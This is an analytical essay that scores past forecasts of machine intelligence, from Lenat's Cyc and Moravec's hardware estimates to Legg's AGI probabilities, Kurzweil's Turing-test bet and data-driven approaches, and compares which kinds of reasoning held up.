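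Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, agrees "wholeheartedly" with Lenat that AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world. He describes Lenat's use of logic as a classic approach that Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. His own system relied much more on the formulas of science, which give exact answers rather than the default assumptions that common-sense rules provide. Reviewers in 2009 generally liked its answers about numbers but found that it misinterpreted many ordinary questions. In 2023 OpenAI let ChatGPT, a learned system that handled the language, send calculations to Wolfram's hand-built one.

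IBM's Watson relied much more on text. It beat two champions of the American quiz show Jeopardy! in February 2011, finishing with $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. IBM had given it about 200 million pages, including encyclopedias and news reports. For each clue, Watson searched these pages, produced many candidate answers and scored them by more than a hundred methods. One method might check whether a candidate was the right kind of thing, and another whether its dates fitted. A statistical model trained on old clues determined how much weight each score had.

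People wrote Watson's scoring methods by hand, and it also used hand-built databases and word lists. But its engineers reported in 2010 that it could answer fewer than 2% of clues by looking them up in such databases. Most of its facts came from text written for human readers, and it learned from examples how much weight to give each score. This was evidence, a year and a half before the ImageNet result, that a machine could use a vast amount of written knowledge without anyone translating it into logic.

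Observers disagreed about what Watson's victory meant. The philosopher John Searle, repeating his Chinese room argument, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that Watson did not know it had won. An error during the match raised a more practical doubt. Watson answered "Toronto" in the category "U.S. Cities". A rule requiring a U.S. city would have prevented the mistake, but IBM's engineers had avoided strict rules about categories because Jeopardy! clues often break such rules. IBM later tried to sell Watson to hospitals, with disappointing results. The match is therefore better evidence about answering factual questions than about general intelligence.

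### The premise that failed

The weakest part of Lenat's argument was the claim that people had to type in common sense because programs could not get it from text. He had a good reason to believe this, since the statistical methods of the time mostly counted which words appeared near each other. In his 1995 paper, he asked how a program could tell which kind of pen is meant in "The box is in the pen" and "The pen is in the box", which contain the same words, and wrote that "statistics, colocation, and frequency do not resolve such questions".

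Language models do use statistics, but much richer ones. Hardly anyone writes that you have to be awake to eat, but people do write that someone woke up and had breakfast, or that a child fell asleep halfway through dinner and left the rest. A model that has to predict the next word in millions of such passages makes fewer mistakes if its weights reflect the connection between eating and being awake. Most writers don't state common-sense facts, but these facts affect which words come next, so a model can learn them from the text.

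Sentences like Lenat's became a standard test, the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. Guessing gets about half right. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-2 in 2019 and 88% for GPT-3 in 2020. Some of the sentences were on the web, so the models might have seen them during training. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a larger test with about 44,000 new problems, compared with 94% for people. Wolfram recalls that as late as 2019 Lenat hoped to solve the original challenge by combining Cyc with Wolfram Alpha.

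Lenat had argued specifically that text written for people leaves out common sense, and that paid specialists would have to write it out in formal logic. His forecast is therefore not borne out by the fact that people wrote all the text, and in that sense typed in the knowledge, though this is why human labour still matters so much to AI.

His claim that learning requires prior knowledge was partly right. A trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples, which a small or untrained network cannot do. This fits his slogan that "the more you know, the more and faster you can learn". But a network gets its first knowledge from training, without anyone writing rules for it. That training requires far more text than any person could read, and other forecasters argued for relying on so much data.

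| Part | Claim | 2005 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Machines understand language and learn from it | Miss | Hit |
| Mechanism | Hand-coded common sense makes this possible | Miss | Miss |
| Timing | Within ten years of 1995 | Miss | Miss |
| Labour | A paid staff writes down a critical mass of knowledge | Partial hit | Partial hit |

Lenat's forecast of the labour required was partly right. His staff wrote the million axioms he had asked for, which many people had thought impossible, but these were not enough to do what he expected.

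### Logic as a checker

Cyc's defenders reasonably argue that its critics judge it by the wrong standard. In *Doug Lenat 1950–2023*, Marcus quotes the AI researcher Ken Forbus, who credits Cyc with being the first to show that logical representations can scale to "significant portions of commonsense". Forbus says that companies now have databases with billions of facts, but that Cyc can still express more of the thoughts people have. Lenat chose a richer language partly because a database can easily record that Austin is in Texas, but it is harder to record what one government believes another wanted.

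Lenat and Marcus argued for combining language models with hand-coded knowledge in a 2023 paper, published the year Lenat died. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, such as explaining its conclusions, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. They thought language models fell short on many of these and that a system like Cyc could help by rejecting false statements and showing where a conclusion came from. This is a serious argument because users can check how such a system reached its answer, as they could with the proofs in the Semantic Web's design.

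The paper also reverses Lenat's 1995 plan, in which he expected hand-coded knowledge to enable Cyc to read and then learn the rest by itself. In 2023 people still checked each new axiom by hand. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models would read text, help translate it from English into Cyc's logic, and suggest new knowledge, which could then be checked using logic.

Mathematics has come closest to this arrangement. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced in November 2026 is written in Lean, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. In such work, a language model proposes steps, and a small program called a kernel tests whether each one follows from the rules. If a step fails, the model can try another. The test doesn't depend on the model being reliable, and the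 kernel rejects an invalid step however persuasive it sounds.

Lenat deserves some credit for anticipating this division of labour. In 1995 he suggested using Cyc as "a final sanity check" after statistical software had interpreted a spoken sentence. In his example of a typing error, someone rests his bare toes on a warm wooden "sock", and Cyc could work out that the writer meant "dock". But programs for checking mathematical proofs had existed since the late 1960s, and the later change was that AI began to write the proofs, so predicting that logic could check them does not beat a "no change" baseline.

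Knowledge engineers can also point to Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Volunteers had written more than 200,000 theorems for it by 2025, and AI systems have learned from them and built on them. This large body of hand-coded knowledge turned out to be valuable, but in a field where terms have exact definitions and rules have no exceptions. The rule about seeing Tom's nose fails during a power cut, and somebody has to foresee that exception or find a way to learn it.

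Formal checking therefore shows that logic can be used to judge reasoning in mathematics, and the idea that logic would check the output of statistical systems was partly right. This does not support the forecast that a machine's knowledge would come from hand-coded common sense. Even in mathematics, the kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the intended conjecture. Mathematicians still have to check that by reading the definitions.

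## Forecasts from computing power and from learning on large data

Lenat expected machines to become intelligent once people had typed in enough knowledge. Other forecasters at the time thought intelligence would come from faster computers, or from programs that learned from more examples. AI companies eventually relied on both, so these forecasts are the obvious ones to compare with the three families. People who argued from computing power gave dates but said little about how the machines would work, while those who argued from data described a method but gave no dates.

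### Moravec's estimate from the retina

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a person in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so replacing a retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

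Moravec cited IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in support of his estimate. In 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with the equivalent of a thirtieth of the speed Moravec attributed to the human brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth efficient at chess, but he had no separate evidence for that fraction, so the match doesn't really test his estimate.

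The least reliable step is scaling from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec (2004) writes in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his first estimate, in the early 1970s, was 10¹² operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead and got 10¹⁴.

Others got higher figures than Moravec. Anders Sandberg, commenting alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, counted signals between groups of neurons and arrived at 10¹⁶. He also thought that scaling up from the retina by number of neurons would raise Moravec's figure ten- to a hundredfold, but by his own numbers it would lower the figure by that much. Kurzweil's 1999 book multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*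 (Bostrom 1998) compared several estimates, from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷, and argued that superhuman AI would arrive by about 2033.

### From a speed to a date

The computing power that a given sum could buy had grown exponentially for decades, so forecasters could turn a required speed into a date:

years = doubling time × log₂(speed needed ÷ speed available)

According to Moravec, individual AI programs ran at about 500 million instructions per second in 1998. His target was 200,000 times as fast, which is 17.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 200,000). The last column of the table shows the result if matching the brain takes 100 times as much computing power as he thought.

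| Doubling time | 10¹⁴ a second | 10¹⁶ a second |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2016 | 2022 |
| 18 months | 2024 | 2034 |
| 24 months | 2033 | 2046 |

A hundredfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power is 6.6 doublings, which moves the forecast date by 7 to 13 years if computing power doubles every one to two years. People could therefore disagree widely about the brain and still forecast dates in neighbouring decades. The full range of estimates, from 10¹² to 10¹⁷, moves the date by 17 to 33 years. The doubling time matters just as much, since changing it from one year to two delays Moravec's target by nearly 18 years.

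Moravec's dates are later than the pace he reported implies. He wrote that computers were doubling in performance every 12 months. At that rate, home computers would reach his target in 2016, but he forecast "before 2030". In the 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that closing a millionfold gap would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", although yearly doubling would close it in 20. His dates fit the slower growth of earlier decades, which proved a better guide to later growth than yearly doubling.

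### Checking the dates against hardware

In January 2025 Nvidia began selling the RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. It can do about 105 trillion calculations a second. By that measure, the machine Moravec forecast arrived five years before his deadline, and performance had doubled about every 18 months since 1998.

This measure favors Moravec, because the price leaves out the rest of the computer and a graphics card reaches this speed only when it can do many similar calculations at once. A home computer's main processor, which is closer to what he had in mind, is still a few hundred times slower than his target. But neural networks need the kind of calculation that graphics cards do well, so it seems reasonable to count the cards.

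Kurzweil set a higher threshold and an earlier date. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, by about 2019. A graphics card at roughly that price could then do about 13 trillion a second, so his forecast was too high by a factor of about 1,500. Even the 2025 card falls short of it by a factor of nearly 200.

AI also turned out to need more than a computer as fast as the brain. The brain estimates cover the computing power needed to run a finished mind, but developers must first train the network. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. Moravec's home computer would have needed more than 6,000 years to do that many.

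Moravec predicted part of this. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those inside robots, to process large sets of training data, after which companies would copy the result to huge numbers of machines. AI companies now work much like this, though a factory computer of that size would still have needed six years to train GPT-4.

Moravec was wrong about who would pay to develop AI. He thought it had to wait for cheap hardware because he saw no reason to "tie up a rare twenty-million-dollar asset to develop one ersatz-human" when there were millions of inexpensive real ones. David Villa, another commentator on the article, suggested spending the money anyway. Moravec replied that it would take hundreds of millions of dollars and that too few people saw a need. OpenAI later spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. Such spending could make commercial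 sense because, by Moravec's own point about copying, a company that trains one system can sell its services to millions of people.

### What a speed leaves out

Robin Hanson asked whether computing power was really the limit on progress. Moravec's examples of steady progress, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because success there seemed to depend on fast computers. Those researchers had instead chosen problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge. Moravec answered that human intuition requires "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed. Hanson then asked whether faster hardware would supply that knowledge, and Moravec replied only that computing power determined the pace of progress "under current circumstances".

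The physicist Wlodzislaw Duch wrote that machines needed the right structure as well as speed. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which ran from 1982 to 1992 and had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but "not much came out of it". AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes a similar criticism of Kurzweil from 2011 by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Allen argued that software does not improve exponentially just because chips do, and that researchers would first have to understand human cognition in depth. He was right that hardware needed a method to go with it, but the method that worked did not require a deep understanding of human cognition.

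Moravec suggested a method for the last stage. In *Rise of the Robots* he imagined four generations of robots, with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a person. The last would get its reasoning from "far more sophisticated descendants of today's theorem provers and expert systems". He had noticed in 1998 that learning mattered more as programs grew, yet he expected the highest human abilities to come from the tradition of hand-written programs.

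### Legg's probabilities

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, forecast when "roughly human level" artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (December 2009). AGI means AI that can handle about as wide a range of problems as people can. Legg considered 2025 the most likely year. His average was 2028, and he put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

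He thought that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He expected that within about ten years learned models, such as the deep networks of the time, would do the job of the brain's cortex alongside reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. This is a fair outline of how companies build AI systems in 2026. They first train a network to predict text and then adjust it with rewards. He underestimated how much computing power the training would take, although he wrote that growth in computing power would remain important.

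At the end of 2011 Legg also said he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato, the closest early match, appeared in 2022. It could caption pictures, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it did not process sound.

| Part | Claim | Stated date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
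| Destination | Person-sized robots do simple household chores by 2010 (Moravec) | Miss | Partial hit |
| Destination | A system has learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language by the end of 2019 (Legg) | Miss | Hit |
| Mechanism | Large computers do the training, and companies copy the result (Moravec) | Undecidable | Hit |
| Mechanism | Human-level reasoning descends from theorem provers and expert systems (Moravec) | Undecidable | Miss so far |
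| Mechanism | Learned models do the job of the cortex by about 2019 (Legg) | Partial hit | Partial hit |
| Timing | A home computer does 10¹⁴ instructions a second before 2030 (Moravec) | Hit, counting graphics cards | Hit, counting graphics cards |
| Timing | A $1,000 computer does 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by about 2019 (Kurzweil) | Miss | Miss |
| Timing | The fastest supercomputer does 10¹⁸ calculations a second by 2020 (Legg) | Partial hit | Hit |
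| Labour | Nobody devotes a supercomputer to AI (Moravec) | Undecidable | Miss |

Legg's supercomputer forecast was close. The fastest machine of 2020 reached 0.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and another passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. Moravec predicted large household robots much too early, but he also expected small robot vacuum cleaners that would return to a dock to recharge, and these were on sale by 2004.

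It is not yet clear whether Legg was right about AGI itself. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports his current definition, an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. He would want it to pass a broad set of tests, and then for teams of people to spend months looking for a weakness without finding one. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview, reports that in September he kept to his forecast of a 50% chance by 2028. Legg, who had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came, also rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that it had already arrived with GPT-6 Astra.

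Legg's probabilities can't usefully be scored at the end of 2026. He later described his curve as log-normal, a lopsided shape with a longer tail of late dates. If such a curve starts in 2010, peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028, it puts almost exactly half of its probability before the end of 2026. The Brier score is then about 0.25 whether or not one thinks AGI has arrived.

Legg's range was probably too narrow for what he knew in 2009. The researcher Carl Shulman commented under the post that equally well-informed people disagreed, and that Legg needed a good explanation for this to be 90% sure. Legg replied that the few people he had asked who followed both neuroscience and AI gave similar dates, but admitted that his sample might be biased. In 2011 he told an interviewer that there was a 10% chance of human-level AI arriving after 2050. This is inconsistent with his range, which gave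 only about a 5% chance of it arriving after 2036, but he said at the end of 2011 that his forecast had not changed.

### The bet on the Turing test

In 2002 Kurzweil also bet Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. In this test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange text messages with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and a human life to draw on, while Kurzweil expected researchers to copy the workings of the brain.

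Turing left the details open, so the two men had to settle them. According to Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to do two things:

1. Convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
2. Get a median rank at least as high as two of the three people when the judges rank all four from least to most human.

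The second condition is harder to meet, because a judge may think that all four are probably human and still find the computer the least convincing. Each session consists of at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass.

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, convinced a third of the judges in five-minute chats at a London event that it was human. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil did not count this as passing the test, though he stood to gain from doing so, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

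The 2025 experiments were much better. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then pick the human. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked it 36% of the time without those instructions, and they picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

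This comes close to what Turing described, but it would not win the bet. In two hours, a judge has time to catch a contradiction or a slip in the invented life story, and the bet's committee can choose judges who know how language models fail. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) describes disagreement over whether language models have passed the Turing test and, among people who think they have, over whether the models are intelligent. A bet with a fixed procedure can at least settle whether a machine passed.

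The bet was apparently still open in December 2026. Its rules provide for a final session in 2029, and anyone who calls for an earlier one has to raise the money. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, is about this exact contest, and forecasters there have put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%. If he wins, he will have been right about the outcome and its timing but wrong about the method, because AI companies trained language models on text without copying the workings of the brain. He will probably also have been wrong about the hardware threshold, so the correct date would be poor evidence for the argument he used to predict it.

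### Learning from a billion words

Hanson's question about where the knowledge would come from had a partial answer by 2001, when Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft published *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*. They studied the small text-checking problem of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "principle" and "principal" or "then" and "than". Researchers had usually trained programs for this on a million words or fewer. Banko and Brill used up to a billion, from news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, and tested the programs on a million words from the Wall Street Journal.

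As with language models, nobody had to label the examples, because a program can hide a word such as "principal" in well-edited text, guess which word belongs there and check its guess against the original.

Banko and Brill compared four learning methods on one narrow task. Each method's accuracy rose by a roughly steady amount with every tenfold increase in text, and was still rising at a billion words, when it was around 95%. More text generally helped more than a better method did. They suggested that researchers reconsider how they divided their money between inventing algorithms and collecting text. They did not forecast machine intelligence, and results on a single narrow task would have been weak evidence for such a forecast.

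In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that speech recognition and translation had advanced further than other language tasks because people already produce examples of them in their ordinary work. A translated document, for instance, gives a program both the input and the correct output. They also described software that fills holes in photographs using parts of similar pictures, which worked badly with thousands of pictures to choose from and well with millions. Norvig had raised practical doubts about the Semantic Web in 2006, and the three now recommended having programs learn meaning from text people had already written.

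"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" gave excellent advice to "follow the data" and use unlabelled text, but was less right about which models to use. It favoured simple models that store a huge number of specific cases, such as Google's table of how often sequences of up to five words occurred in a trillion words of web text. Such a table has no information about a sequence missing from that text. A neural network can handle a new sequence because its weights reflect what similar sentences have in common. More elaborate models therefore performed better once researchers had enough computing power to train them on that much text.

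### Compressing Wikipedia

Marcus Hutter, who had supervised Legg's doctorate, backed a similar idea with a prize. In 2006 he offered €50,000 for programs that could compress 100 million bytes of Wikipedia into the smallest possible file. Compression has to do with intelligence because a good predictor can store text cheaply. If a program gives the next word a probability p, it needs

log₂(1/p) bits

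to record that word. Suppose the text so far is "You have to be awake to" and the next word is "eat". A program that gave "eat" a probability of 1/2 needs one bit, while one that gave it 1/1,024 needs ten. A program that knows more about the world predicts better, so its file is smaller. Hutter's claim was that compressing text really well would require understanding it. He set no date for that.

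The best compressed file shrank from 18.3 million bytes in 2006 to 15.3 million in 2017. In 2020 Hutter made both the text and the prize ten times as large, and by 2024 the record for the new text was about 111 million bytes out of a billion. The winning programs predict text very well for their size but can't answer questions about it, so some progress in compression evidently requires no understanding in any useful sense.

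Hutter's rules excluded the programs that would have supported his claim. The size of an entry includes the decompression program, since entrants could otherwise hide the text inside it, and the program must run on modest hardware. In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Hutter and other researchers at DeepMind used a language model with 70 billion weights to compress the same billion bytes to about 83 million. That is well below the record, but the model takes up more than 100 times as much space as the original text.

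| Part | Claim | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Accuracy keeps rising as programs learn from more text (Banko and Brill) | Hit |
| Mechanism | Unlabelled text teaches programs more than hand-made descriptions (Halevy and colleagues) | Hit |
| Mechanism | Simple models with many stored cases beat elaborate ones (Halevy and colleagues) | Miss |
| Mechanism | Predicting text really well requires understanding it (Hutter) | Partial hit |
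| Labour | People supply the examples in the course of ordinary work (Halevy and colleagues) | Partial hit |

The last verdict is only partial because AI companies also pay people to write and grade answers. None of these authors predicted when machines would reach human level, so they had less opportunity to be wrong than Moravec, Kurzweil or Legg.

### Similar arguments that failed

A comparison of these forecasts with the web visions should include people who argued in the same ways and failed. Hugo de Garis, who worked at a research laboratory near Kyoto in the 1990s, planned to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. In the same commentary on Moravec's paper, Dan Clemmensen mentions de Garis's attempt to simulate neurons on reprogrammable chips. The chips would evolve small networks by trial and error, keeping the ones that did best, and de Garis would then combine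 tens of thousands of these networks into one brain. The machine that engineers built for him had room for about 75 million neurons. He intended it to control a robot kitten, but it never did, and the Brussels laboratory he had moved to went bankrupt in 2001.

De Garis was wrong about what would be built, how and when, even though he relied on neural networks and fast-improving chips, as later successful systems did. He had no good way to make thousands of separately evolved networks work together. The number of neurons was also a poor target. GPT-3 has only about 5 million neurons in its main processing layers, and most of what it learned is in the 175 billion weights that connect its parts.

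In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that researchers could build a detailed simulation of a human brain within ten years. He was counting on supercomputers and improving measurements of nerve cells. The Human Brain Project, which he led at first, ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union support and cost about €600 million in total. It produced useful brain maps and software but no working simulation of a human brain.

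Learning from data also had failures, such as Google Flu Trends, which launched in 2008 and estimated the spread of influenza from what people typed into Google's search engine. In the winter of 2012–13 its estimates for the United States reached about twice the official figures, and Google stopped publishing them in 2015. Google had checked 50 million search terms for those that rose and fell with flu, but it had only 1,152 official figures to compare them with. With so many terms and so few figures, some terms were bound to match by chance. Banko and Brill's programs, by contrast, could be checked against a correct answer at every "then" and "than" in a billion words.

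## Which ways of reasoning held up

De Garis and Moravec both relied on fast-improving chips, but de Garis's artificial brain never worked, while the home computer Moravec predicted arrived five years earlier than he expected. The technology a forecaster believed in is therefore a poor guide to the forecast's accuracy, and the kind of argument behind the forecast might be a better one.

### Six kinds of argument

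A way of reasoning is the kind of argument a forecast rests on. Most of the forecasts scored so far used one of these six:

| Way of reasoning | Form of the argument | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural analogy | The web resembles a brain, and brains think, so the web will come to think | Heylighen and Bollen, Goertzel, Kelly |
| Common standards | If many independent people publish data in the same form, software will be able to do new things with it | Berners-Lee and colleagues |
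| Accumulation | Once there is enough of something, a new ability will appear | Lenat, de Garis |
| Trend | A measured quantity has grown at a steady rate, so it will reach a certain level by a certain date | Moravec, Kurzweil, Markram, Legg on supercomputers |
| Small-scale result | A method already works on a small problem, so it will work on a bigger one | Banko and Brill, Halevy and colleagues, Legg on learning |
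| Work and reward | Somebody has to do the work, and people do what they gain from | Doctorow, Shirky, Norvig, Montfort |

These ways of reasoning overlap, but a forecast can be classified by the assumption that would ruin it if false. Lenat's forecast would fail if there were no critical mass of knowledge, even if his staff entered facts quickly, so it belongs under accumulation. Moravec's date for a fast home computer depended only on continued growth in computing power, so it belongs under trends. His belief that such a computer could match a person also depended on a threshold. Kelly counted links as if a certain number would be enough, but the count mattered only because he thought links were like synapses.

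Some authors gave a separate argument for one part of a forecast. Moravec thought nobody would use a supercomputer to develop an artificial person when real people were so cheap. Hanson expected that AI researchers would import Cyc's knowledge because they had no comparable source. Both arguments are about reward, so both claims count under work and reward.

The counts below leave out a few claims that fit no category, including Hutter's about what predicting text involves and Shirky's case against deduction, which was about logic. They also leave out survey votes, Gartner's adoption figures, Kelly's claims about matters such as spam, and Kurzweil's bet, which is still open.

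### The verdicts side by side

Each cell gives the number of hits, partial hits and misses, in that order. Timing verdicts are as of the stated date, or "the near future" for the Semantic Web. If an author gave a date for a destination, the date counts under timing. All other verdicts are as of December 2026.

| Way of reasoning | Destination | Mechanism | Timing | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural analogy | 1 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 3 | 0 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 2 / 0 |
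| Common standards | 0 / 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Accumulation | 1 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Trend | 0 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 3 | none |
| Small-scale result | 1 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| Total of the above | 3 / 3 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 9 | 1 / 2 / 9 | 0 / 5 / 0 |
| Work and reward | 1 / 1 / 0 | 3 / 3 / 0 | none | 5 / 3 / 2 |

Forecasters based seven claims about mechanism on analogies, common standards or accumulation, and one was a partial hit and six were misses. Of the four claims based on small-scale results, two were hits and one was a partial hit. The only hit on timing was Moravec's date for the home computer, which he based on a trend. Trends were less accurate when forecasters used them to date something other than computing speed, such as Moravec's household robots or Markram's simulated brain. Kurzweil's date for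 computing speed was also a miss.

Arguments from work and reward have the best record, with only two misses in 18 claims. That record somewhat overstates how reliable they are, because Doctorow made eight of the claims and none of the 18 had a date. It is also easier to predict correctly that people will not bother to do something than to predict what they will build.

Both misses, Moravec's and Hanson's, were about people developing AI. The successful forecasts were mostly about website owners, whose habits anyone could already observe.

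### Whether destinations did better than mechanisms

If a hit counts as one point and a partial hit as half, the first five ways of reasoning scored 50% on destinations and 29% on mechanisms. Nine forecasts made claims about both. The destination scored higher than the mechanism in five of them (those by Heylighen and Bollen, Kelly, Berners-Lee and colleagues, Lenat, and Legg), and the two scored the same in the other four. If each of those five were equally likely to favour either one, there would be a 1 in 32 chance that all five favoured the destination.

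A forecast of what machines will be able to do is more likely to be right than a forecast of how they will do it, because several methods may lead to the same ability. Suppose there are five ways to build a machine that answers questions, each with an independent 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A forecaster who predicts the machine and names one of the five methods therefore has a 67% chance of being right about the machine and a 20% chance of being right about the method, without any special insight into either.

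The passage of time improved the results even more. Judged on their stated dates, the same nine destinations included no hits, one partial hit, seven misses and one undecidable case. Lenat's forecast that machines would understand language was a miss in 2005 and is a hit in 2026, because of work he had not expected to succeed. Anyone who used these forecasts to plan would have been badly misled, even about the destinations.

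### How many misses came from labour

Three of the nine forecasts that got the mechanism wrong did so because they misjudged the labour involved. Server operators never installed the system that Heylighen and Bollen needed, and few website owners wrote ontologies or rules for Lucy's agent. Kelly thought the web would learn without a department of programmers, but AI companies needed large ones. Goertzel's web mind may be a fourth case, because it needed a great many site owners to run its programs, but by his own figures the web also lacked the computing power.

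The other misses had different causes. Lenat's staff typed in far more knowledge than he had asked for. Markram had ten years of funding. Neural networks outperformed the simple models that Halevy and colleagues favoured, although people had supplied enough text for either kind.

Labour explains most of the failed forecasts about the web but few of the other failures. Some of the web forecasts did mention it. Heylighen listed cooperation between servers as a condition, and Berners-Lee and colleagues described an office manager entering the clinic's data. Their weak point was that they said much less about what the server operators or the office manager would gain from it.

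### What larger studies add

About twenty forecasters are too few to rank six ways of reasoning, but other researchers have studied much larger collections of forecasts. The best-known study is by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), which includes an essay by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, describes the study's roughly 280 experts, who made about 28,000 predictions on politics and economics. For each question, they gave probabilities to three outcomes, such as growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The average expert did slightly better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third probability, and slightly worse than the simple rule of assuming the recent past would continue.

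The experts' style of thinking made more difference than their qualifications. Tetlock called those who applied one big idea everywhere "hedgehogs" and those who combined many sources "foxes". The foxes did better, partly because they learned more from surprises. According to jasoncollins.blog's review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, after an unexpected result foxes changed their probabilities by 59% of the amount the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that hedgehogs did worse in their own fields than outside them.

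Tetlock found that forecasters who relied on one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and that simple extrapolation did better than most experts. The first finding fits the poor record of analogies such as "the web is a brain", and the second supports the use of trends. But Tetlock's questions were about matters such as elections and growth rates, where it is usually safe to predict that things will continue as they are. Extrapolating from the chatbots of 2005 could not have predicted language models.

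Research on technology forecasts supports the same conclusion about timing. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Numerical methods were more accurate than judgement, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), which covers a 2012 report on this research for the US Defense Department, says the advantage of trend methods over opinion was in timing.

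The accuracy of a forecast also depends on its subject. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected in 1967 to arrive by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. That makes Moravec's success with hardware look less like luck, but also less impressive. None of this is strong evidence. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in such exercises and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, partly because so many of the forecasts were too imprecise to judge.

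The main collection of predictions about AI itself is the one used in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It has 257 predictions, 95 of which give a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these 95 to a single year and found dates scattered across the century, with gaps of fifty years between experts. The most common prediction was that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away, made by 34% of the supposed experts and 39% of the supposed non-experts. Predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

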